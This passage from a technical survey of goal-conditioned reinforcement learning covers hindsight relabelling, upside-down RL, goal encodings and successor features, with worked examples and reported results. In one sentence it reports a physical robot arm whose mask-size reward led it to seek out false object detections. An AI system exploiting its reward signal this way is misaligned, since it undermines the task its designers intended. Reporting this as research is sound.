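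Relabelling changes the goal to fit the outcome, so it is poorly suited to teaching an agent which outcomes to avoid. Ståhlberg and Geffner also found this problem in a puzzle where the agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. An agent that wastes the gluten-free ingredients can never finish, but by then it has usually fed someone. The algorithm therefore stores the attempt as a success for the goal of feeding those children, and the agent gets no evidence that running out was a mistake. Some runs still produced good policies by chance.

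Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, apply a similar idea to robots whose states are lists of numbers. They observe that when an agent reaches a state, it succeeds at every goal which that state satisfies, so one recorded state can serve as an example for many goals. Their method gives the network a reference state g and a *query* q, a list of zeros and ones that marks which numbers have to match. The agent succeeds in state s′ if

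(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of ones in the query and ε is a tolerance. Suppose the reference state has a cube at 20 cm and the gripper at 35 cm, and the robot ends with the cube at 20 cm and the gripper at 50 cm. With the query (1, 0), only the cube counts, so the error is 0 and the robot has succeeded. With (1, 1), the error is (0 + 225) / 2 = 112.5, and the robot has failed unless the tolerance is enormous.

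During training the algorithm draws queries at random, so no one has to specify which numbers describe the cube. Vélez García and colleagues added the method to five offline learning algorithms and tested them on manipulation tasks from OGBench. The method raised average success from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0%. Agents trained only on the numbers that the benchmark uses for scoring reached 60.6%, but each of those agents can pursue only one kind of goal. In simple mazes where the state is just a position, the method made almost no difference, as one would expect if its benefit comes from ignoring irrelevant numbers.

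The method can also lower success rates. In a maze for the four-legged ant, the rate fell from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another, perhaps because the network had to spread its capacity over many queries. A single trained network could position a cube, lift it into the air or move the gripper to a given place, depending on the query, but it remained poor at matching a cube's position and orientation together.

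### Instructions written afterwards

Relabelling an attempt with a sentence requires a way to describe what the agent achieved. *ETHER* (2023) describes an early solution called HIGhER, which trained its own instruction generator on successful attempts, so the agent needed some successes before relabelling could begin.

A pretrained language model removes that requirement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, using a version of Craftax with 22 standard instructions, such as "collect wood" and "defeat zombie". They trained the agent without any of the game's rewards. After each attempt, a program turned the agent's observations and actions into text, and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, suggested instructions that the agent had carried out. To assign rewards, the algorithm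 converted each step and each instruction into lists of numbers and counted a similarity above 0.9 as success. The new instructions also went into a store from which the agent drew its next commands, favoring those it carried out only some of the time.

After ten million steps, the agent's average success rate on the standard instructions was 33.1%, compared with 18.2% for an agent trained on those instructions with the game's true rewards. The difference was largest on tasks with several stages. The relabelling agent made a wooden pickaxe in 77% of attempts and defeated a zombie in 88%, while the other agent succeeded in 2% and 3%. The other agent's rewards were accurate, but it earned them too rarely on these tasks to learn much from them. The relabelling agent was worse at "wake up", where the other agent scored 91%. The relabelling agent's store held only ten instructions, and Zhang and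 colleagues think it lost skills that rarely appeared there.

The relabelling agent also did well on rewordings not seen in training, such as "pick up logs from the ground" for "collect wood". This is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears, because rewording doesn't affect an agent that ignores its instructions. The agent trained on true rewards had almost identical overall scores on the original and reworded instructions, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its repeating a few simple behaviours whatever the instruction.

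Labelling errors are another risk. A language model may misread a long attempt and credit the agent with something it did not do, so Zhang and colleagues added some instructions generated by fixed rules. With a lower similarity threshold, the agent learned faster at first, but it was also rewarded for partly finished tasks and ended up performing worse.

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies relabelling to agents that are language models. A second model reviews each completed attempt and identifies goals the agent achieved unintentionally. The relabelled attempts then serve as demonstrations for supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce example outputs.

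### Learning without values

Supervised learning can replace value estimation. If an attempt ended in cell 3, the algorithm treats each action in that attempt as a correct example of how to reach cell 3 and trains the policy to copy it. The best-known methods are *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, in which the command is a state to reach, and *upside-down reinforcement learning*, in which the command can also be an amount of reward and a number of steps. Upside-down reinforcement learning is named for taking reward as an input, since a value function gives reward as an output.

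Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, express the policy as a count. For a state s, a desired total reward d and a number of steps h,

B(a | s, d, h) = Nₐ(s, d, h) / N(s, d, h)

N is the number of recorded stretches of behaviour that start in state s, last h steps and earn a total reward of exactly d. Nₐ is the number of those that begin with action a. In practice, a neural network approximates the ratio Nₐ/N, so that it can also respond to commands that do not occur in the records.

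The corridor ramble shows how this differs from HER. The agent was in cell 2 three times before it reached cell 3. It went left with five steps remaining, left with three remaining, and right with one remaining. A supervised learner given the command "reach 3 in one step" correctly goes right. Given "reach 3 in three steps", it goes left, which also works because it has time to come back. But if the command doesn't include the number of steps, the learner goes left two times out of three, because the agent did so in the record. From the same record, HER favours going right, which it values at 0.9, against 0.729 for going left.

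To make the agent improve, Srivastava and colleagues train the network only on the best episodes so far. They choose new commands between the average reward of the highest-scoring episodes and one standard deviation above it. If those episodes average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the next commands are for rewards between 100 and 120. The command changes as the agent acts, so after a step that earns 5, "100 in 50 steps" becomes "95 in 49 steps". Training only on the best episodes may make the agent stop obeying commands for low rewards, because it sees few examples of them after early training.

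A *decision transformer* applies the same principle using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes in the whole sequence of past states, actions and rewards. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) explains that this amounts to a single round of upside-down reinforcement learning on a fixed set of recordings. An *online* decision transformer then collects new attempts and trains on them, with a term added to the training objective to keep its actions varied.

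Commands can also express a comparison. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents to obtain more than, exactly or less than a given reward. They made training examples by comparing past attempts in pairs. If one attempt earned 5 and another earned 3, the first became an example of "more than 3". They first tested this on a machine with six levers, where lever 1 always paid 1, lever 2 paid 2, and so on. For "exactly 4" the agent nearly always pulled lever 4. For "less than 4" it usually pulled lever 3, although levers 1 and 2 would also have satisfied the command. For "more than" commands it tended to pull lever 6.

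The results were different in CartPole, where an agent earns reward by keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart. For "more than" commands, the agent earned only slightly more than the stated amount, and for "less than" commands, it earned far less. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the mix of training examples caused the difference. The lever agent kept only its last 100 attempts, which earned increasingly high rewards, while the CartPole agent kept all of its attempts. Many outcomes can satisfy a comparison, and which one the agent produces may depend on which past attempts it happened to keep.

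### Repeated copying and its limits

Does copying successes lead to the best policy? With one goal, it does so gradually. Suppose an agent can take either of two actions. Action A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.6. At first the agent uses them equally and succeeds 75% of the time. Of every 100 attempts, 45 are successes with A and 30 are successes with B. A policy that copies the successes therefore chooses A with probability 45/75 = 0.60 and B with probability 0.40. Its success rate is

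0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.78

After a second round, the probability of A is 0.54 / 0.78, or about 0.69, and the success rate is about 81%. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The odds in favour of A grow by half each round, so the success rate approaches 90%. If B never reached the goal, a single round would eliminate it.

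Relabelling breaks this steady progress when there are several goals. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-step example. The agent can try to stay where it is or move to a second state, and either action works with probability 0.6. Each state is the goal in half the commands. The best policy always tries to reach the commanded state and succeeds 60% of the time.

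Now suppose the agent follows this best policy, and the algorithm relabels every attempt with the state that the agent actually reached. Half the attempts used "stay" and half used "move". Of 100 attempts, 50 end in the first state, 30 of them after "stay" and 20 after "move". The new policy for the first state therefore chooses "stay" with probability only 0.6, and the same happens with "move" for the second state. Success falls to

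0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Further rounds don't help, because the agent still uses each action half the time when averaged over the two commands. The next relabelled dataset therefore has the same proportions and produces the same policy. More data doesn't help either. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods, by contrast, are guaranteed to find the best policy in this problem.

Relabelling mixes attempts made under different commands. If the agent tries to move but accidentally stays put, that attempt counts as an example of how to stay. This disrupts the steady progress in the earlier calculation, where every attempt had the same goal and each round built on the previous one. An algorithm could restore that progress by copying only the attempts that reached the goal they were given, but it would again have too few successes to learn from.

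Commands for reward have a related weakness, which is that the agent can mistake a lucky outcome for one that its action reliably produces. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 10 or −20 with equal probability, for an average of −5, and a safe action always gives 5. The records contain 100 examples of each. About 50 episodes earned 10, and all of them began with the gamble. An agent given the command "10" will therefore always gamble and earn −5 on average, whereas it would have earned 5 with the command "5".

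Keeping only the best episodes makes the problem worse. If the agent stores the top 100 of these 200 episodes, it keeps the 50 winning gambles and 50 safe episodes, and discards every loss. The stored rewards have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the exploration rule of Srivastava and colleagues, applied to the whole store, generates commands between 7.5 and 10. These commands make the agent more likely to gamble, and further wins gradually replace the safe episodes in the store. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the agent can usually repeat a reward it has earned before, which does not hold in every random environment. The original proposal for upside-down reinforcement learning includes a suggestion to use average rewards in such cases. If the gamble were labelled with its average reward of −5, "5" would be the highest command with any examples,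 and the agent would respond to it with the safe action.

In 2025, Štrupl and colleagues showed that repeated copying converges to an optimal policy in a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same effect. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, the result is close to optimal. In the one-step example, when the actions work with probability 0.99, copying reaches a success rate of about 98.0%, against a best possible 99%. This helps explain why the methods have done well on many games and simulated robots, which have little randomness.

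For any fixed number of rounds, adding a tiny amount of randomness to a deterministic environment changes the success rate only slightly. For an unlimited number of rounds, Štrupl and colleagues prove the corresponding result in two special cases, when training includes a suitable range of starting situations and when the deterministic environment has only one optimal policy. Their analysis needs neither condition if each update also mixes in some uniformly random behaviour, which approximates the online decision transformer. In environments that are already random, a very small change in the dynamics can make the success rate jump. All these results assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and a policy that fits the data perfectly, so they don't cover the errors of a real neural network.

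### Commands beyond the data

If no recorded example matches a command, the counting formula gives 0/0, but a neural network still produces an action based on what it has learned from similar commands. This extrapolation can be useful. For example, an agent that has hit a ball at several speeds might correctly hit harder when given a higher target speed. Srivastava and colleagues rely on this when they ask for slightly more than the agent has achieved. But if the total reward available in the corridor never exceeds 1, no action can satisfy "collect 2 within 3 steps", and the network cannot signal that the command is impossible.

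An agent's own actions can also make its command impossible. Suppose the highest total reward it can get is 100, its command is "100", and its first step gives a reward of −20. The updated command is "120", which it can't achieve from any state. Srivastava and colleagues saw this in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and during testing they capped the desired reward at an estimate of the maximum. In Ashley and colleagues' CartPole experiments, when the agent was told to get "exactly" a given reward, its results roughly matched the command over most of the range but fell slightly short for the highest rewards.

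When goals are states, a command can require a journey that no single recording covers, even though every part of it appears in the data, as in OGBench's stitching tasks. Vélez García and colleagues note that goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, the offline form of this approach, has no explicit method for determining what is reachable beyond the recorded journeys.

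## How a goal is encoded for the policy

Many agents first convert a goal g into a list of numbers, called an *encoding* ψ(g), and the policy becomes π(a | s, ψ(g)). Suppose a user specifies cell 8 of the corridor with a photograph taken there. A good encoding of the photograph identifies the cell but leaves out irrelevant details, such as the time of day and the dirt on the floor.

"Dual Goal Representations" (Park et al.) defines two requirements for a goal encoding ψ(g). An encoding is *sufficient* if some policy that receives only the state and ψ(g) achieves the best possible value, V*(s, g), for every state and goal. It is *noise-invariant* if all observations of the same underlying situation have the same encoding. The raw photograph is sufficient but not noise-invariant, because pictures of cell 8 at noon and at midnight differ in almost every pixel. An encoding that outputs 0 for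 every goal is noise-invariant but not sufficient, because the policy can't distinguish one goal from another. The cell number meets both requirements.

An arbitrary code word for each cell is also sufficient, although such words do not carry over to new cells. A sufficient encoding guarantees that a good policy exists, but a network may not find it easily, so the form of an encoding matters as well as its content.

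### A goal as a list of distances

Park and colleagues propose describing a goal by the temporal distance to it from every state. They call this list the *dual goal representation*. In the corridor it has ten entries:

| Goal | From 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
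| Cell 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Nearby goals have similar lists of distances. The lists for cells 7 and 8 differ by 1 in every position. Replacing the cell numbers with code words would not change the distances, so the encoding depends on how the environment works and not on how someone describes its states.

The distance is defined as d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g). From cell 5 to cell 8 the value is 0.729, and the logarithm of 0.729 to base 0.9 is 3. In a deterministic environment, d* is the length of the shortest path. In a stochastic one, it can differ a little from the average number of steps. For example, if a trip takes one step or three with equal probability, the average is 2 but d* is about 1.95.

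The paper proves two theorems about the exact list, the first of which is that the list is sufficient. The proof uses a policy that looks up the distances from the states each action might lead to, then picks the action with the highest expected value of γ to the power of the distance. At cell 5 with goal 8, the entry for cell 6 is 2 and the entry for cell 4 is 4, so the policy goes right.

The other theorem is that the list is noise-invariant, provided that each observation could have come from only one situation. The noon and midnight photographs of cell 8 show the same target, so they have the same best value from any starting point, and therefore the same distances. If cells 3 and 8 looked identical in photographs, the theorem would not apply.

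Outside small puzzles, the full list is too long to write down and the distances are unknown. Park and colleagues therefore train a network on recorded behaviour to estimate values in the form

V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. The goal's part, ψ(g), usually has 256 numbers. It stands in for the full list because combining it with φ(s) gives an estimate of the distance from any state s. A separate learning algorithm then trains a policy that takes ψ(g) as its goal input.

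They tested this on 20 tasks from OGBench, 13 with numerical states as input and seven with images. The table shows some results with goal-conditioned implicit V-learning (GCIVL), a relative of implicit Q-learning that estimates the values of states but not of actions.

| Task | Raw goal | Learned distance encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 16% | 28% |
| Moving one cube | 52% | 89% |
| Moving two cubes | 35% | 60% |
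| Ant dribbling a ball | 47% | 31% |
| Average of the 13 numerical tasks | 34% | 41% |
| Large ant maze, from images | 26% | 40% |
| 16-button puzzle, from images | 65% | 0% |

The average on the numerical tasks rose from 33% to 39% with a second learning algorithm and from 20% to 23% with a third. The encoding matched or beat the raw goal on five of the seven image tasks. It scored zero on the other two, both button puzzles, as did four other learned encodings. This is probably because a learned encoding processes the goal image separately from the current image, while an agent with the raw goal can stack the two images and compare them button by button. The raw-goal agent also scored zero when Park and colleagues made it process the images separately.

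They also tried exact distances, on a Lights Out puzzle in which pressing a button toggles it and its neighbours. They encoded each board by its distances from 64 random boards. The agent learned faster and solved more puzzles, even though the encoding contained no information that wasn't already in the board. However, they encoded both the current board and the goal this way, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

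### Equal distances, opposite actions

Hierarchical methods such as HIQL also take their goal encodings from a value function. In HIQL, one policy picks intermediate states and passes them in encoded form to a second policy, which chooses the actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that an encoding that predicts values perfectly can still be useless for choosing actions.

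From cell 5, goals 4 and 6 are both one step away and both have a value of 0.9. An encoding that keeps only the distance, |s − g|, is 1 for both. This is enough to predict the value, but not to choose between going left to goal 4 and right to goal 6. The signed difference, s − g, is 1 for goal 4 and −1 for goal 6, so a policy can tell them apart.

Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding Z *action-sufficient* if

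I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here A is the best action, G the goal and S the state. The left-hand side, a conditional mutual information, measures how much knowing the full goal would reduce uncertainty about the best action, given the state and the encoding. If goals 4 and 6 are equally likely, this quantity is one bit when the encoding is the distance alone and zero when the encoding is the signed difference. Whenever it is above zero, the policy has a minimum error that more data can't remove.

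This is consistent with the sufficiency theorem because the dual representation contains the distances from every state, not just the current one. In the table of distances, the lists for goals 4 and 6 both have a 1 in the column for cell 5. The policy needs the entries in the columns for cells 4 and 6, which are 0 and 2 for goal 4 but 2 and 0 for goal 6. Any encoding of the goal alone that gives the right value from every state must contain the whole list. HIQL's encoding also takes the current state as input, so it can discard everything except the value at that state.

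A learned encoding can also lose this information through small errors. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 100 steps away, stepping towards the goal instead of away from it changes the value by only about 0.007. A value estimate that is off by 0.01 would be nearly correct but might still lead the policy to choose the wrong action.

Hyeon and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small grid world with two movable cubes, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. Success correlated much more closely with action sufficiency than with value sufficiency. An encoding that kept only the direction to the target, not the distance, did well, while one that kept only the value did badly.

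To fix this, they train the encoder together with the policy that chooses the movements, so that the encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict good actions. They prove that if this policy's training loss is within ε of the minimum, the missing information is at most ε. In a variant of HIQL, joint training raised success from 16% to 41% with three cubes, from 1% to 28% with four, and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with image inputs. Passing on the raw intermediate state, which loses nothing, reached only 23% with three cubes, probably because the irrelevant details make the state hard for the other policy to predict. With two cubes, however, the jointly trained variant reached 42%, while ordinary implicit Q-learning, with no hierarchy or learned encoding, reached 69%.

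### From near goals to far ones

Another advantage of distances is that they add up along a route. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) asked in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* when this should allow a policy trained only on nearby goals to reach distant ones.

Their answer depends on *planning invariance*. A policy has this property if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the best route there. In cell 0, for example, it does the same thing for goal 8 as for goal 4 or goal 2. One way to get this property is to choose actions that minimise a *quasimetric*, a distance function that obeys the triangle inequality

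d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for every waypoint w. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ between the two directions, as it must if the corridor has a one-way door.

Suppose such a policy acts optimally for every pair of cells less than some distance c apart. A goal up to twice as far away has a waypoint within distance c, and the policy already takes the right action for that waypoint. It therefore acts optimally for goals up to 2c away, and by the same argument up to 4c, 8c and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that this extends to the whole environment.

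The guarantee requires the policy to have mastered short trips everywhere. An agent that has practised only in cells 0 to 4 has no guarantee in cells 5 to 9, even if its distances add up. Planning invariance alone is also not enough, because a policy that moves at random treats goals and waypoints identically but reaches neither reliably.

Real networks make errors that build up each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measure this with η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the goal is twice as far away. If a policy always succeeds at 10 metres and η is 0.8, it succeeds 80% of the time at 20 metres, 64% at 40 and 51% at 80. Myers and colleagues treat 0.5 as a critical value because above it the total range of goals a policy can reach, weighted by its success rate, grows without limit. But a policy with η = 0.5 would succeed only about once in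 a thousand attempts after ten doublings.

In a simple navigation task, a method with a quasimetric network had an η of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for several methods that used straight-line distance between encodings. The methods that gained least from explicit planning also generalised best to distant goals, as the theory predicts. Myers and colleagues then trained simulated ants on goals at most 10 metres away and tested them on more distant ones. Some methods still succeeded part of the time, but none generalised perfectly. The quasimetric network also outperformed a standard one in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid.

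Zhou and Dong (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that policies trained to copy recorded behaviour got worse when relabelling used goals from further in the future, even when they were tested only on nearby subgoals. The agent's action is easy to infer from the state one step later but hard to infer from the state 50 steps later. Reinforcement learning objectives reduced the damage, but with both kinds of training, longer horizons made the policy's actions depend less on the goal and more on the current state. Improving the goal encoding does little for a policy that barely responds to its goal.

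### A test with exact distances

A learned encoding may improve performance because of the distance information it contains or because it changes the size and format of the goal input. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in five OGBench mazes in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* Because the layout of a maze is fixed, they could calculate exact shortest paths between its cells. They replaced the learned encoding with a list of the goal's distances from up to 256 landmarks and changed nothing else.

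In six of nine comparisons using GCIVL and contrastive RL, there was no clear difference between exact and learned distances. Exact distances did better in two, by 6 and 20 percentage points, and worse in one, by 8 points. Over the five GCIVL tasks, exact distances averaged 48% and learned distances 51%.

The learned distances might already have been good enough, so Sakib and colleagues also damaged the exact ones. They measured the damage by reconstructing distances from the list:

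d̂(s, g) = min over i of [d(aᵢ, s) + ψᵢ(g)]

where aᵢ is a landmark. With landmarks at cells 0 and 6 of the corridor, the estimate for the trip from 5 to 8 is the smaller of 5 + 8 and 1 + 2, which is 3. In the large ant maze, they added increasing amounts of fixed noise to the list, either to every entry or only to the largest distances. The heaviest noise of the latter kind tended to rank distant goals in reverse order, yet success fell by only 6 points with GCIVL and 5 with contrastive RL. None of the 16 noise settings produced a clear change.

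They then replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each maze cell, and afterwards examined how the agent's own position was encoded. The table shows GCIVL's results in the large ant maze.

| Goal input | Agent's position | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | Raw coordinates | 16% |
| Learned distances | Raw coordinates | 32% |
| Exact distances | Raw coordinates | 30% |
| Random numbers for each cell | Raw coordinates | 32% |
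| Raw goal | Fourier features added | 71% |
| Learned distances | Fourier features added | 84% |

The random numbers worked as well as the distances, so these agents seem to have used the encoding mainly to identify the goal's cell. The same random numbers improved performance by about 40 points more when they described the agent's own cell than when they described the goal.

Random numbers for each cell require a map of the maze, but Fourier features require only the agent's coordinates, x and y. Sakib and colleagues drew a fixed random matrix B with 128 rows and added to the agent's observation the numbers

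sin(2πB(x, y)) and cos(2πB(x, y))

Each row of B defines a wave with its own direction and length. For a wave eight cells long in the corridor, cell 5 gets the pair (−0.71, −0.71) and cell 6 gets (−1, 0), so neighbouring cells have clearly different but related codes. This wave gives cells 0 and 8 the same pair, but 128 different waves together can distinguish them. The longest waves tested, at about eight maze cells, worked best. The features also roughly doubled success in a medium-sized humanoid maze. A wider network made no difference, and merely rescaling the coordinates reduced success to 7%. It is still unclear why the features help.

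These results weaken the case for using distances in the mazes where Park and colleagues reported gains. Their improvement from 16% to 28% in the large ant maze is no greater than the improvement from random numbers. It may come from dropping irrelevant detail, since only two of the 29 numbers in a raw goal there give a position, while a cell's code leaves out the ant's joint angles. The result is compatible with the theorem of Myers and colleagues, which concerns policies that choose actions by minimising a distance, because a network that receives distances as inputs need not use them.

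The design of the network also affects how useful exact distances are. When Sakib and colleagues used cross-attention, which lets a network weight the entries of the list according to the agent's state, exact distances reached 63% in the large ant maze and learned ones only 36%. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention to adjust a learned distance encoding to the agent's current state. This improved success on all but one of the navigation tasks with numerical inputs, but left it unchanged or lower on manipulation tasks. Its component meant to highlight differences between state and goal contributed less than four points in navigation. In Sakib and colleagues' experiments, cross-attention added 23 points on its own but no clear improvement once the agent's position had its own code. Part of the benefit of attention may therefore come from giving the network another way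 to use the agent's position.

The study covers only offline navigation from numerical states. The recordings probably cover nearly every cell, so the agents could learn each random code during training, and the test provides little evidence about goals with entirely new codes. The position features brought no benefit in the point mazes, where the coordinates already make up much of the input. The 84% score is below the 91% that HIQL scored in the same maze, and contrastive RL already scored about 82% there without the features.

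Sakib and colleagues also did not test exact or damaged distances on manipulation tasks, where the gains of Park and colleagues and of Hyeon and colleagues were largest. Those gains still hold, although similar controls might point to a different explanation for them. Even in the large ant maze, the learned goal encoding added 13 points on top of the Fourier features.

### Marking the target in the camera image

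The encoding matters more when the goal involves an object that did not appear in training. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot arm its goal as a *mask*, an extra black-and-white image with a white box where the target appears in the camera's view. A program redraws the mask at every step, so the box moves and grows as the arm approaches the target.

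One study trained two simulated arms to reach for any of 15 household objects and tested them on five others, with 11 training runs per arm. Agents given a mask of the target object reached it 99.9% of the time, whether the object was familiar or new. Agents given the target's exact 3D position succeeded about 99% of the time on both, but that position is hard to measure outside a simulator. Agents learned poorly when the goal was a code for the object, a photograph of it or a pretrained model's encoding of its name.

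An earlier, smaller study by the same group, *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (Wang, Bellinger and colleagues, 2025), gives exact figures for a grasping task with five training objects and three new ones. The researchers counted contact with one side of the gripper as success.

| Goal input | Familiar objects | New objects |
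|---|---|---|
| Code for the object | 13% | 20% |
| Photograph | 62% | 28% |
| Mask | 89% | 90% |

The agent given object codes had hardly learned the task, so its score on new objects is weak evidence about generalisation. The result with photographs is more informative, because that agent had learned to handle familiar objects and its success rate then fell by more than half on new ones. A mask avoids this problem because it shows the agent where the target is rather than what it is, and the white box that marks a new object looks much like the one that marks a familiar object.

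On a physical robot, a pretrained detector has to find the object from a written description, so success also depends on the detector. When Wang and colleagues switched from perfect masks to ones from the detector Grounding DINO, success on new objects was 82% with only the target on the table and 67% with two other objects present. A policy trained on the detector's masks from the start did far worse, succeeding 21% of the time on familiar objects.

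Shahriar and colleagues transferred a policy trained with perfect masks to a physical arm, again using Grounding DINO. The arm came within 15 centimetres of familiar objects in 24 of 25 attempts, and of new objects in 23 of 25 attempts on each of two test sets. They also trained a policy from scratch on a physical arm. It learned to reach four objects in 60,000 steps with another detector, Detic. It failed with Grounding DINO because its reward depended on mask size and it learned to seek out false detections.

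Because the mask follows the target, the policy can handle some changes of goal during an episode. The arm trained with Detic had practised only on stationary objects, but it followed a plastic banana it had never seen while a researcher pushed the banana around the table with a stick. The mask helps less when the target is out of view. A wheeled robot had to turn until it found its target, and it performed slightly worse than one that received the target's position throughout. A box around a cup also doesn't show the arm that it should grasp the cup by the handle.

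## Goals given as reward functions

A single target state can't express every goal. A user might want an agent to go to the nearer of two cells, to reach one cell while avoiding another, or to keep running at a certain speed. A reward function can specify all of these, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent needs new training for each one. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* tries to avoid this by having the agent learn about its environment in advance, without any rewards. When a user later supplies a reward function, the agent must act well after only a little arithmetic, with no further learning or planning.

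### Predicting events instead of rewards

The usual approach goes back to Peter Dayan's 1993 *successor representation*, which predicts how often an agent following a fixed policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. These predictions don't depend on the reward, so they remain correct when the reward changes.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from states to *features*, which are numbers that describe what happens in a step. Suppose a robot collects coins and gems. Its features φ are (1, 0) when it picks up a coin, (0, 1) when it picks up a gem and (0, 0) otherwise. If a list of weights w gives the worth of each item, the reward for a step is φ · w. The value of an action under policy π is then

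Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

(Work on this method usually leaves the first step undiscounted.) The *successor features*, ψ(s, a), are the discounted totals of coins and gems that the robot can expect if it takes action a and then follows π. The robot can learn them like any value function, by treating each feature as a reward. A new goal then requires only a new w.

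Suppose that at a junction ψ(left) = (4, 1) and ψ(right) = (1, 3).

| Weights w | Goal | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Collect coins | 4 | 1 | Left |
| (0, 1) | Collect gems | 1 | 3 | Right |
| (−1, 2) | Collect gems, avoid coins | −4 + 2 = −2 | −1 + 6 = 5 | Right |

These values are exact for the stored policy, but that policy may be poor for the new goal. In the last row, the robot earns 5 if it goes right and then behaves as before, which includes picking up a coin that now gives a reward of −1. Going left may also be worth more than its listed value, because the room on the left might hold many gems that the stored policy ignores while collecting coins, and ψ leaves out gems that the policy never picks up.

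The method also assumes that only the reward changes. If the floor becomes slippery, ψ will be out of date. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) addresses this problem.

### Choosing among stored policies

An agent with several stored policies can do better. *Generalised policy improvement*, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in the same paper, evaluates every stored policy on the new goal and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

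π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Suppose the robot has a second policy that collects only gems, with ψ(left) = (0, 4) and ψ(right) = (0, 3). For w = (−1, 2), left has a value of 8 under this policy and right has a value of 6. The highest value under either policy is now 8, so the robot goes left. It repeats the comparison at every step, so the policy that determines its action can change from one room to the next.

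If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state, and sometimes better than all of them. Barreto and colleagues also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. When the values are exact, the shortfall is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × φₘₐₓ × (distance from w to the nearest practised weights)

where φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of the feature list. With γ = 0.9, φₘₐₓ = 1 and weights of length 1, returns lie between −10 and 10. If the nearest practised weights are 0.1 away, the robot loses at most 2. If they are 1 away, the bound is 20, the whole range, and guarantees nothing. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends such guarantees to rewards that the features cannot reproduce exactly.

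Barreto and colleagues tested the method in four connected rooms, where an agent collected good objects and avoided bad ones on its way to a goal. The value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, whose return was about twice that of Q-learning. In another test, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the eight test goals were new only to its policies.

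Generalised policy improvement can't discover behaviour that no stored policy shows. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveller with two stored policies, one for the best coffee and one for the best food. Other places serve both, but the traveller has to research the city to find them. Suppose coffee and food each have a reward weight of 0.71. Going straight to the best café earns 0.71. Doing the research, which carries a penalty of 0.07, and then choosing a place that scores 0.71 for both coffee and food earns about 0.93. But under either stored policy, research only delays a visit to the usual place, so the traveller never does any.

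### One network for many policies

*Universal successor features*, ψ(s, a, z), replace the list of stored policies with one network. The extra input z identifies a policy by the reward weights for which it is best. The value of that policy on any task w is ψ(s, a, z) · w, so the agent can evaluate a policy suited to one task on another. Setting z = w directly gives a policy suited to the new task, as in the networks of Schaul and colleagues. The agent can also try several values of z and take the action with the highest value, which is generalised policy improvement.

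The separation also helps during training because the agent can use the features recorded at each step to calculate the reward for any weights and learn about policies it has never followed. In the traveller example, Borsa and colleagues trained a network on only the coffee and food tasks but drew many random values of z. The network learned policies for mixed tastes, and its results were close to optimal.

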